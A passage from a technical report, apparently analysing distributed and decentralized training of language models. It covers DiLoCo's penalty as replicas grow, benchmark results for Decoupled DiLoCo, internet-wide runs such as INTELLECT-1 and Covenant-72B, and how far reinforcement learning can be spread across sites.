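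The estimate rests on very little data. The data cover one to eight replicas, which is three doublings, and reaching 10,000 takes about ten more. The estimate also assumes that each doubling raises the loss by the same percentage. Charles and colleagues tested four formulas for how loss depends on model size and replica count, and the one that makes this assumption was the least accurate at predicting the results for the 2.4-billion-parameter model. In the most accurate formula, the exponent on model size depends on the number of replicas. This formula isn't suitable for extrapolating to 10,000 replicas either, because with enough replicas the exponent turns positive and the formula predicts that larger models do worse than small ones.

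Horoi and colleagues have since tested far more than eight replicas, training models with 178 million parameters on up to 128 replicas and models with 512 million on up to 64. They also developed a variant called IsoLoCo. When replicas average their outer gradients, a few directions of change tend to dominate the result. IsoLoCo gives all directions in each weight matrix the same strength before it applies the outer momentum. Most of the benefit came from weakening the dominant directions.

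The next table shows their losses converted into compute with the same rule as before, alongside Epoch AI's extrapolation. Each figure is the compute needed relative to one replica using the same method.

| Replicas | Epoch AI's rule | DiLoCo, 178 million | DiLoCo, 512 million | IsoLoCo, 178 million | IsoLoCo, 512 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 64 | 2.3 | 9.6 | 5.9 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
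| 128 | 2.6 | 27 | Not tested | 9.3 | Not tested |

Epoch AI's rule works well for eight replicas but badly for more. In the smaller model, each doubling of replicas raised DiLoCo's loss by more than the one before, and the last doubling, from 64 to 128, multiplied the penalty by 2.8. A developer who doubled the number of machines at that point would get a worse model despite having twice the computing power. With larger models and better averaging, the penalty grows considerably more slowly as replicas are added. With IsoLoCo, the 512-million-parameter model came fairly close to the rule even at 64 replicas.

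The penalties come partly from the test's design. Horoi and colleagues kept the total batch fixed, so each of the 128 replicas had only 4,096 tokens per step, the length of two training texts. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) shows mathematically, for a simplified form of DiLoCo, that splitting a fixed batch among more workers adds noise to training, but that adding workers always helps if the total batch grows so that each worker's share stays the same.

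A growing batch uses more compute, though, and may not improve the model enough to justify it. *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD* (2025) reports a test of this with 150-million-parameter models. Adding replicas improved the result, but data parallelism improved faster when it received the extra compute. The replicas' updates also became less alike, with the similarity between their outer gradients falling from 30% with two replicas to 10% with 16.

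It is also unclear how widely IsoLoCo's gains apply. Decoupled DiLoCo tested the same equalizing step and found that simpler averaging methods worked better in its system, which merges a small part of the model at almost every step.

### Decoupled DiLoCo's results

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* provides the best evidence on models closer to the ones people use. Google trained versions of its Gemma 4 models on text and images, using eight replicas that did not wait for one another, and scored each model on seven text and seven vision benchmarks. The table gives average scores in percent for runs without simulated hardware failures.

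| Model | Training tokens | Text: data-parallel | Text: Decoupled DiLoCo | Vision: data-parallel | Vision: Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |
| 5 billion | 1 trillion | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Mixture-of-experts, 2.8 billion active | 170 billion | 68.4 | 67.9 | 54.9 | 55.1 |

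The two methods are about equal on text. On vision, Decoupled DiLoCo was behind in all three of the shorter dense runs, and the 5-billion-parameter model did worse on all seven tests. The deficit disappeared when that model trained on a trillion tokens. The 2-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern and was 1.5 points ahead on vision after 1.3 trillion tokens. The method seems to suit long training runs, which a frontier developer would do.

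Mixture-of-experts models were a harder test, because training has to spread work evenly among the experts and each replica could do this only for its own share of the data. The team still found comparable scores for models with 2.8 and 3.8 billion active parameters. These models are much smaller than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters.

Google DeepMind's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), reports an average benchmark score of 64.1%, against 64.4% for data parallelism. The figures appear to come from the 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. Training that model on a trillion tokens instead of 72 billion took 14 times the compute and raised the data-parallel average by 8.5 points. At that rate, gaining 0.3 points would take about 10% more compute. But the benchmarks are too noisy to measure a difference this small. The average vision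 score varied by 0.9 points across data-parallel runs that differed only in their simulated hardware failures. The scores therefore rule out a large loss of quality, but not the 6% to 9% penalty that Charles and colleagues measured for four replicas.

The announcement also reports that the required bandwidth falls from 198 Gbps to 0.84 Gbps, a roughly 240-fold reduction. These figures come from the simulation described earlier, with eight data centers instead of two, while the quality comparison comes from a separate test. Synchronizing less often reduces the bandwidth by a factor of 24, using 4-bit values by a factor of 4, and sending data while the chips compute by the remaining factor of about 2.5.

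The team's 12-billion-parameter run used real long-distance links to connect eight replicas across four US regions. Douillard reports that the links between regions carried 2 to 5 Gbps, which existing connections between data centers can often provide, and that training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronization. The team calls that comparison somewhat contrived because the conventional data-parallel run had no extra bandwidth reserved for it, whereas a developer would reserve some for a large project. The team reported no benchmark scores, so the run provides no evidence on quality.

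### How much depends on tuning

In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) found a far larger loss when they added DiLoCo to nanochat, a small open-source program that covers every stage of building a chatbot. They trained a model with about 550 million parameters on eight workers that synchronized every 100 steps, then fine-tuned it on conversations and exercises. The ordinary version scored 33% on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, and 44% on a set of easy science questions. The DiLoCo version scored 25% and 24%, no better than guessing. Switching to data parallelism for the later stages did not help. They suspect that training with DiLoCo had left the model with internal representations that fine-tuning could not repair.

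A simpler explanation is that their DiLoCo run went badly from the start. Its loss before fine-tuning was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the baseline's. Acker and colleagues say this is consistent with earlier work, but Charles and colleagues found a gap of only 0.045 for the same model size and number of replicas. The longer interval may explain some of the difference, but the settings probably explain more, because Acker and colleagues took them from research that used AdamW, while nanochat trains most of its weights with Muon.

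Google's team also fine-tuned its 5-billion-parameter models and found no such collapse. The Decoupled DiLoCo version scored lower on a hard knowledge test (18.6% against 21.4%) but much higher on school mathematics (35.4% against 23.8%). Coding and multilingual results differed little. The team concluded that DiLoCo has to match data parallelism during pretraining, because later training stages will not close a gap.

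Careful tuning can also make a method look better than it is. Charles and colleagues predicted the settings for their 10-billion-parameter runs in two ways. Single-replica DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.086 with one set of predictions, which was better than data parallelism, and 2.103 with the other, which was worse. That 0.8% difference is larger than any gap between the methods at that size. Only one of the two ways could produce settings for data parallelism, so the baseline had only one set. With either set, two-replica DiLoCo had a lower loss than the baseline, so that result is more reliable.

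A follower also has to tune these methods, and it cannot search for the best settings at full scale, where a single run may take months. Charles and colleagues found that the best outer learning rate depends on the number of replicas and the synchronization interval but hardly on model size, so a developer can find it with small models. The best ordinary learning rate and batch size do change with model size, so the developer has to extrapolate them, as for any large run.

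### A few large sites or thousands of small machines

The penalty depends on how many replicas train separately, not how many chips they use. A site with 100,000 chips and a fast network counts as one replica, so a follower with two to ten such sites is within or just beyond the range that researchers have tested, where the losses are modest. By Epoch AI's rule, ten replicas need about 1.6 times the compute, so ten equal sites would accomplish as much as the chips of six or seven sites in one place. Two sites would lose almost nothing, judging by the 10-billion-parameter runs.

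The problem is much worse for a network of thousands of small machines. With a batch of 100 million tokens, each of ten sites would process 10 million tokens per step, but each of 10,000 machines would process only 10,000. Horoi and colleagues' results suggest that the penalty with that many machines could be far above Epoch AI's factor of 6, although no one has tested this with a large model. Groups of machines can share a replica, as in Pluralis-8B, but only by exchanging data over slow links at every step.

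Some techniques that hide slow communication also work less well with many replicas. *LACCO* (2026) compares several on a model with 134 million parameters. In one, Eager DiLoCo, each replica goes ahead with its own latest update while it waits for the others'. With two replicas, the loss was almost the same as with standard DiLoCo, because a replica's own update makes up half of the average. With 16 replicas, it makes up only a sixteenth, and the loss was 10% higher than with standard DiLoCo. The paper's own method stayed within 1% of standard DiLoCo throughout, but standard DiLoCo had itself become 7% worse at 16 replicas.

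Even for a few large sites, the published comparisons are far smaller than frontier training runs. The largest run with a published quality comparison, Google's 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, used 3 × 10²² FLOP. The largest models of late 2026 probably used 30,000 to 170,000 times as much. The gap has generally narrowed as models have grown, and it would be surprising if two sites did much worse with a bigger model. But the gap for four replicas stayed the same from 2.4 to 10 billion parameters, and no published comparison covers eight or more replicas of a model with 20 billion or more parameters. A follower might plan for up to 15% more compute with two to four sites and up to 60% more with ten, plus some extra if its links force it to synchronize less often than about every 30 steps.

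## What have developers without a giant cluster trained so far?

Since 2024, a few startups have trained language models on machines spread across cities, countries and continents. Most of the machines belonged to other companies or to volunteers, and data usually traveled between them over ordinary internet connections. These training runs were far smaller than those for frontier models, but the largest described here used about 16 times as much compute as the largest published test comparing DiLoCo with data parallelism.

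Prime Intellect, a startup that rents out chips from many providers, began in July 2024 with OpenDiLoCo, an open-source version of Google DeepMind's method. The company used it to train a 1.1-billion-parameter model across three countries on two continents, and the chips spent 90% to 95% of the time computing.

### A 10-billion-parameter model on three continents

Three months later, Prime Intellect began training a model about nine times as large. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes the model, which has 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10²² FLOP. The run lasted 42 days, from October 10 to November 22, 2024. Thirty contributors supplied machines with eight H100s each. Some were companies, such as Hugging Face and SemiAnalysis, and others were individuals known only by their usernames. Training began on four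 machines and grew to as many as 14, or 112 chips, in up to eight data centers in North America, Europe and Asia.

Each machine held a full copy of the model and trained alone for 100 steps (H = 100), which took about 38 minutes. The machines then exchanged outer gradients, using 8 bits per value instead of 32. Synchronizing less often cut traffic by a factor of 100, and using fewer bits cut it by another factor of 4, for a total of 400. In each exchange, a machine sent and received almost two copies of the update, or about 150 gigabits. How long this took depended on where the machines were.

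| Location of machines | Median exchange | Share of time computing | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.7 minutes | 96% | 41% |
| United States and Europe | 6.4 minutes | 86% | 37% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 7.8 minutes | 83% | 36% |

With no exchanges, utilization was 43%. The times imply an effective speed of about 1.4 gigabits per second (Gbps) within the United States and 0.3 Gbps worldwide. The private network software that connected the machines was a bottleneck, especially between continents, and fast links sometimes slowed for no apparent reason. Prime Intellect's program therefore kept measuring link speeds and changed the order in which machines passed on data to avoid the slowest links.

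At the worldwide speed, ordinary data parallelism would have taken half an hour to exchange 32-bit gradients after every 23-second step, so the chips would have been computing for about 1% of the time.

The shares in the table leave out interruptions between rounds. Jaghouar and colleagues began the final phase at step 74,700, about 80% of the way through, so the run had roughly 93,000 steps. At 38 minutes per hundred steps, that is about 25 days of computing, or 60% of the 42-day run. The exchanges would add at most another five days, and interruptions probably account for most of the remaining 12. Whenever a new machine joined, the others paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the model. When four of 12 machines dropped out at once, the team went back to an earlier saved copy.

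INTELLECT-1 performed roughly as well as other models trained with similar compute. It scored 37.5% on the knowledge test MMLU, while Meta's LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, which were trained on the same number of tokens in conventional clusters, scored 35.1% and 46.9%. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a text, INTELLECT-1 scored 72%, below the LLaMA models' 78% and 81%. Epoch AI rates its overall ability about the same as that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from the same period trained with similar compute. DiLoCo therefore probably didn't cause a very large loss of quality, but its effect can't be isolated from these comparisons because the models were trained on different data.

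Prime Intellect then turned to reinforcement learning with INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3.

### A 40-billion-parameter run that stopped early

Nous Research, another startup, tested its own method in December 2024 by training a model with 15 billion parameters for 11,000 steps, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). It then launched Psyche, a network that uses the Solana blockchain to track participants and coordinate their work. The first large model on Psyche was Consilience 40B, which uses all of its 40 billion parameters for every token. Nous Research planned to train it on 20 trillion tokens, which would have taken 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

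Unlike DiLoCo, this method exchanges updates at every step but makes them very small. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* likens the method to JPEG image compression. Each machine keeps its own running average of past gradients and converts it into a sum of wave patterns. It then sends only the position and sign of the strongest patterns. Leaving out their strength made the messages less than a third as large. Machines start the next step while the updates are still in transit, so each update takes effect two steps late.

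The run stopped far short of its target. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) lists 1.2 trillion tokens for the released model, which is 6% of the plan and corresponds to 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research called the run the largest distributed pretraining run up to then and announced a move "from provability to performance". The company began comparing mixtures of training data on smaller models, and the next models that the Psyche Foundation posted had 4 billion parameters.

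Consilience used almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on all seven benchmarks that Lidin and colleagues ran. Its MMLU score was 24%, no better than guessing. The compression may have contributed, but the training schedule and choice of data probably did too. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of training, which improves the model, and a run planned for 20 trillion tokens would normally be far from that point after 1.2 trillion. Nous Research also chose broad web text and code over data that would raise benchmark scores, and it skipped the usual final phase of training on selected data.

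For a more direct comparison, Nous Research later fine-tuned the chat model Hermes 4.3 twice, once in a conventional cluster and once on 24 Psyche machines. The Psyche version scored higher on a set of benchmarks, and the machines did all of their communication during computation, so they never had to wait for it. But fine-tuning is an easier test than pretraining because it only adjusts a model that already has most of its knowledge.

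### Covenant-72B and the data its machines exchanged

The company Covenant AI trained a larger model, Covenant-72B, and let anyone with suitable hardware take part. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. In their March 2026 paper, Lidin and colleagues called the training run the largest collaborative run of its kind.

Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, enough to hold a full copy of the model. Up to 20 participants contributed to each update, with an average of 17, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. Twenty eight-chip machines have 160 chips in total, equivalent to about 360 H100s. Participants earned rewards through a blockchain called Bittensor. A program called a validator tested whether a sample of their updates improved the model, ranked the participants and chose whose work to include.

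The machines used SparseLoCo, the method that sends only the largest changes, and synchronized every 30 steps. They sent one entry in 64 (about 1.6%), with 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position. Encoding the positions more compactly took too long in practice. The earlier tests on small models had favored sending at least 3%, so Covenant AI's choice was aggressive. When progress began to stall late in the run, the team lowered the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65, which helped.

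Participants alternated 20 minutes of training with 70-second exchanges, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues state that no machine used more than 500 megabits per second for downloads or 110 for uploads, but this does not fit their other figures. Each message contains one entry in 64, at 14 bits per entry, so a message for 72 billion parameters is about 16 gigabits, or 2 gigabytes. Every machine has to download up to 19 of these messages, which would take 10 minutes at 500 megabits per second. At 500 megabytes per second (4 Gbps), it would take 75 seconds, close to the reported 70, so the limits were probably in megabytes. If they were in megabits, the machines would have been computing only about 60% of the time.

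Each machine downloaded about twice as much data per exchange as in INTELLECT-1, in less than a sixth of the time its worldwide exchanges took. Compression made it possible to train a model seven times as large, but the short pauses also depended on fast downloads from Cloudflare, the commercial storage service that held the messages. Many data centers have connections of several gigabits per second, but most homes do not.

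The chips also did less work than the 94.5% figure implies. Each machine processed about 390,000 tokens per step and took 30 steps in 20 minutes. That is 4.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or about 24% of the peak speed of eight B200s in 16-bit arithmetic. Some of the shortfall may come from the fixed 20-minute window, because a machine that finished early had to wait.

Lidin and colleagues tested several models under the same conditions. The next table lists the models' scores and adds the average of the seven scores and each model's training compute, calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens. INTELLECT-1's MMLU score is lower here than above because Lidin and colleagues gave the models no worked examples.

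| Model | Where it trained | FLOP | MMLU | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6.0 × 10²² | 32.7% | 57.7% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | One cluster | 8.4 × 10²² | 41.7% | 61.3% |
| Consilience 40B | Internet | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% | 49.0% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% | 69.6% |
| LLM360 K2 | One cluster | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% | 69.3% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | One cluster | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% | 71.3% |

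Covenant-72B matched K2, an open model with 65 billion parameters, using slightly less compute. It came close to LLaMA-2-70B with little more than half the compute. This is the best result so far for a large model trained over the internet. But LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and training data has improved since. Covenant AI also ended training with 14 billion tokens of selected material, including instructions, code and mathematics. By Epoch AI's rule for additional replicas, 17 replicas would need about 1.7 times the compute of one. Better data could hide a penalty of that size, and detecting it would require training a second 72-billion-parameter model on the same data in one cluster.

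### Volunteers with gaming cards

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B both relied on contributors with eight data-center chips in one machine. Pluralis Research wanted to use chips with too little memory to hold the model. From May 14 to June 23, 2026, it trained Pluralis-8B, which has 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens. *Agora* gives the compute as 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, half as much as INTELLECT-1 used.

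Outsiders contributed 330 machines, more than half of them with Nvidia gaming cards (the RTX 4090 or 5090). Each machine needed a download speed of at least 200 megabits per second, and the median was 703. Only about 60 were active at a time, alongside 44 machines that Pluralis ran itself. Pluralis's machines ran the first and last of the model's seven pipeline stages alone, and the outside machines helped run the five in between.

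All these chips together had about the same peak speed as 40 H100s, or five of the machines used for INTELLECT-1. Pluralis's machines in the first and last stages supplied 30% of it. If the company's other 20 machines had similar chips, outsiders supplied only about 44%. So although the run had hundreds of contributors, most of its computing power probably came from Pluralis.

The system processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Adjusted for the peak speed of the chips, this was 63% of what a similar model achieved on H100s in a single cluster. The chips were busy 54% of the time on average, and less in the middle stages. Some of the idle time came from slow connections, and some from spare capacity that Pluralis kept in the middle stages so that training would not slow down when volunteers left.

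In an earlier volunteer run called Node0, Pluralis compressed the gradients and exchanged them at every step. The messages were small enough, but the machines had to wait for them to arrive. Old gradients are of little use because gradients change sharply from one step to the next, but parameters change slowly enough that an average from a few steps ago is still helpful. For Pluralis-8B, machines that held the same layers therefore averaged 5% of their parameters every 20 steps, covering them all every 400 steps.

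Because training continues during an exchange, a machine that simply copied the average would erase its own recent progress. It instead adds the difference between the average and the value it sent:

new value = current value + (average − value sent).

Suppose a machine sends a parameter value of 1.00 and has changed it to 0.97 by the time an average of 0.98 arrives. The new value is 0.95, which includes both the machine's own change of −0.03 and the shift of −0.02 toward the others.

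The training loss was slightly higher than in a reference run on a single cluster, which covered only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. Both runs used the same compression and partial averaging, so the gap measures the effect of unreliable and uneven machines but not the effect of those methods. Pluralis also set the learning rate to fall over 154,900 steps, and it had dropped by little more than a third when training stopped. The final model is therefore probably worse than it could have been for the same compute.

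More than 600 would-be contributors, counted by internet address, applied to join Pluralis's network, but only 208 got in because it was almost always full. Pluralis limited the network's size partly to protect training. It declined to add its own machines to the slowest stage because more replicas of that stage would have drifted further apart and slowed learning.

### Two clusters 9,000 miles apart

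On November 2, 2026, the company Core Automation reported training a mixture-of-experts model with about 32 billion parameters on two joined clusters instead of many single machines. The clusters were dissimilar and about 9,000 miles (14,500 kilometers) apart, with a 25 Gbps link between them.

Over that distance, a round trip through fiber takes at least 145 milliseconds, about seven times as long as in Nvidia and Oracle's test between Chicago and Virginia. Bandwidth would have been the bigger problem for ordinary data parallelism. Sending a 16-bit gradient for 32 billion parameters takes about 20 seconds at 25 Gbps, longer than most training steps. Sending 4-bit values, as in Streaming DiLoCo, would take about 5 seconds, and doing so once every 100 steps would use very little of the link's capacity.

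Core Automation reported about 1% fewer bits per byte, a measure of prediction error, than with standard training. By the conversion rule for loss, standard training would need about 23% more compute to match that. Google had also found that two DiLoCo replicas outperform data parallelism, but only by about 0.2% at 10 billion parameters. Distance cannot improve a model, so the advantage presumably comes from the optimizer or better tuning. Core Automation's result still suggests that two clusters on opposite sides of the world can train a model of this size without losing quality.

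This arrangement is probably more relevant to a follower than a network of volunteers is. A company or government with a few medium-sized clusters could connect them in the same way, and using two replicas avoids almost all of the penalty that comes with using dozens. The run was still small by frontier standards. Even if the model had used all 32 billion parameters for every token, training it on a trillion tokens would have taken 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half as much as Covenant-72B took.

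### How far these runs are from the frontier

The table compares the four internet runs with Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Grok 4's compute relative to the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | November 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² | 8,000 times |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 times |
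| Covenant-72B | March 2026 (paper) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,000 times |
| Pluralis-8B | June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² | 16,000 times |

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized training runs had used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,000 times less than frontier runs. It found that the compute used in decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold a year for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubted this would happen because decentralized networks would struggle to gather enough chips.

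The more recent runs suggest much slower growth. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, whose training ended 16 months before the Covenant paper appeared. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, no faster than growth at the frontier. At Epoch AI's rate, the largest decentralized run would have reached about 10²⁵ FLOP by December 2026, and none of the runs described here comes close. Frontier runs have also grown, and if the largest now use 1 to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, they use 2,000 to 10,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B did.

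There have been so few runs that one ambitious project could change the trend. At Covenant-72B's chip utilization, about 2,400 B200s could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in three months. That is 15 times as many chips as 20 Covenant participants had together, but far fewer than the largest data centers have.

Estimates of the networks' current computing power also need care. The batch sizes and times in the Covenant paper imply that about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second went into training Covenant AI's model, about 4,000 times less than the throughput of a frontier data center. Epoch AI put the network's effective throughput at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times less than a frontier data center. That figure is close to the theoretical peak of all the active machines in 8-bit arithmetic, including those whose work the validator did not use.

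Most of the gap comes from the number of chips. Covenant AI combined the work of about 360 H100-equivalents at a time, while Colossus 2 has 1.11 million. At 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, Colossus 2 could do all the computing for Covenant-72B in about 18 minutes.

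## Is reinforcement learning easier to spread out than pretraining?

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes successful behavior more likely. Most of the chips in this stage generate text and don't need to exchange data with one another, so they can be almost anywhere.

### What has to travel

A large group of chips runs the current model on math or programming problems and produces several attempts at each one. A checker then scores the attempts, for example by comparing answers with known solutions or running code against tests. A smaller group of chips, the trainer, updates the model and sends the new weights (parameters) back to the first group.

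The trainer updates the model by comparing attempts at the same problem. In a simple version, it gives each attempt an "advantage", which is the attempt's score minus the group's average. If four of 16 attempts are correct, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The update makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely.

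The attempts are only text, so they take up little space. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 run, described below, collected 4,096 attempts per round. Even if each had reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens, a round would have taken up roughly half a gigabyte, compared with 62 gigabytes for the model's weights. The generating machines also need less memory than the trainer, since they store about 2 bytes per parameter instead of 16. The trainer's chips still exchange gradients at every step and need a fast network, as in pretraining.

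### Sending a trillion parameters every half hour

At 8 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 8 terabits. Sending it to a remote site once every half hour requires

8 terabits / 1,800 seconds ≈ 4.4 gigabits per second (Gbps).

Ordinary data parallelism needed 1.6 terabits per second for a model of this size, about 360 times as much as reinforcement learning. But DiLoCo with fragments and 4-bit values needed about 4 Gbps, so reinforcement learning has no real bandwidth advantage over the best pretraining methods. Its advantage is that a single trainer computes all the updates, so adding sites doesn't create the diverging replicas that make DiLoCo less efficient as it grows. Each extra site needs its own copy of the weights, but relay servers can distribute them.

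Newer methods need much less bandwidth because an update leaves most of the generating machines' weights unchanged. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) attributes this to small learning rates combined with the 16-bit format in which those machines usually store weights. Near 0.01, neighboring values in that format are about 0.00006 apart. At INTELLECT-2's learning rate, one step typically moves a weight by at most about 0.0000003, a two-hundredth of that gap. The trainer keeps a more precise copy in which the small changes add up, but after any one step, only about one in 200 weights near 0.01 rounds to a new 16-bit value.

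The trainer can therefore send only the weights that changed, and the remote site can reconstruct the new model exactly. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates with a simplified cost model that this cuts traffic about a hundredfold when 99% of the weights stay the same. In the trillion-parameter example, suppose 1% of the weights change and each changed weight takes 8 bits for its value and about 8 for its position. The link then needs about 90 megabits per second, a download speed that many home connections can reach.

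### How old an attempt can be

If the generating machines waited for new weights after every update, they would often sit idle. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, they keep working with the version they have, and the trainer accepts attempts from a model that is a few updates old. The age of an attempt, in updates, is roughly

(transfer time + generation time + checking time) / time between updates.

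If sending the weights and generating an attempt each take half an hour, and the trainer updates the model every half hour, a finished attempt comes from weights that are about two updates old. Epoch AI gives two to five updates as a common range.

Old attempts do less harm than old gradients. An old gradient is a correction to parameters that have since changed. With an old attempt, the trainer computes the gradient using the current weights, and a correct solution is still correct whichever version of the model wrote it. The trainer can also adjust for how the model has changed since the attempt. When Prime Intellect trained its later model, INTELLECT-3, the trainer multiplied each token's contribution by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when generated. A token whose probability had risen from 0.2 to 0.3 therefore counted 1.5 times as much. The trainer ignored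 tokens with a ratio below 0.5 or above 5.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) tested how the age of attempts affects training in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With attempts up to four updates old, rewards rose as fast as in synchronous training. The model was small and its context was only 2,048 tokens, so the result may not carry over to large models working on long tasks. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) compared training algorithms at a delay of eight updates, and the reward collapsed under one of them, GSPO. The tolerable age therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the model.

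Long tasks may cause more trouble than long distances. INTELLECT-3's generating machines switched to new weights partway through an attempt, so several versions of the model could contribute to one answer. The system discarded any attempt involving more than eight versions. With an update every 25 minutes, an attempt could last a little over three hours before reaching that limit, even if all the chips were in one building. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3* (2025) still describes asynchronous training, which tolerates attempts begun with older weights, as the only practical way to scale up long tasks, because otherwise the slowest attempt holds up each step. A developer that already trains this way loses little more by moving some of the generation to other sites.

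### INTELLECT-2

INTELLECT-2 was the first large test of this approach on machines with many owners. Prime Intellect further trained QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 285,000 mathematics and programming problems. The experiments took two weeks in spring 2025. The company ran the trainer on a cluster it trusted, while outside contributors generated attempts at the problems. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines contributed.

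Relay servers delivered each new version of the weights in 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second. Collecting enough checked attempts for the next update took another 22 minutes in a run with short answers and 29 minutes in the main run, which allowed longer ones. The trainer took 21 or 22 minutes per round. It worked on attempts that were two steps old, so delivery, collection and training overlapped, and Jaghouar and colleagues report that the trainer's chips were seldom idle.

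The contributors' machines did about 4 to 4.5 times as much computing as the trainer, partly because the trainer needs a mix of good and bad attempts at each problem. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group, so the system discarded such groups and kept generating until it had a full batch. Generation also takes more chip time than you would expect from the amount of arithmetic, because chips produce tokens one after another and spend much of the time reading weights from memory.

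Since anyone could contribute, Prime Intellect had to guard against cheating. A contributor might save money by running a smaller model, cutting answers short or choosing easy problems. The main defense, TOPLOC, had each machine record a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values every 32 tokens. A trusted validator then ran the text through the correct model and compared its internal values with the fingerprints. Checking is up to 100 times as fast as generating because the validator can process all the tokens at once, and it only needs to check a random sample. Recording the fingerprints slowed generation by about 1%.

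TOPLOC alone would not catch a contributor who wrote the text with a small model and then ran it through the large one to get valid fingerprints. The validators therefore also checked whether the chosen tokens had plausible probabilities under the large model. To prevent contributors from cutting answers short, they required each answer to reach the length limit or end at a point where the model gave ending a probability above 10%. A formula assigned the problems, so contributors could not pick their own. Contributors who failed a check were penalized and removed from the network.

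The distributed system worked, but the model improved only slightly.

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so the 2.2-point gain there amounts to less than one question. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that QwQ-32B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which left less room for improvement. The run was also meant to teach the model to think for a requested number of tokens, but it ended before the model could do this reliably. INTELLECT-2 is therefore better evidence that scattered machines can supply usable attempts than that they can produce a much stronger model.

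### Why INTELLECT-3 used one cluster

For INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025, Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster of 512 Nvidia H200 chips. It started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Z.ai with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on worked examples took two months, including side experiments.

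The company has not said why it chose one site. The most likely explanation is that 512 chips fit easily in one rented cluster, so spreading them across sites would have added work without adding capacity. The fine-tuning stage also ran one training job across all 512 chips, which relied on the cluster's fast network. During reinforcement learning, steps took more than twice as long when the weights were not replaced in the middle of attempts.

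Slow links would not have ruled out a distributed version of the reinforcement learning stage. At 16 bits, the weights are 212 gigabytes, which would take 48 minutes to send at INTELLECT-2's speed. Attempts would have been about two updates older, well within the limit of eight. Sending only the changed weights could have cut the delay to around a minute if about 1% of them changed per update. Senghaas and colleagues used 16 machines for training and 44 for generation, so nearly three-quarters of the chips could in principle have been away from the training site.

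INTELLECT-3 improved much more than INTELLECT-2 had. It scored 88.0 on AIME 2025 and 69.3 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 82.0 and 61.5 for Z.ai's finished version of the same base model. INTELLECT-3's scores were still rising when training stopped.

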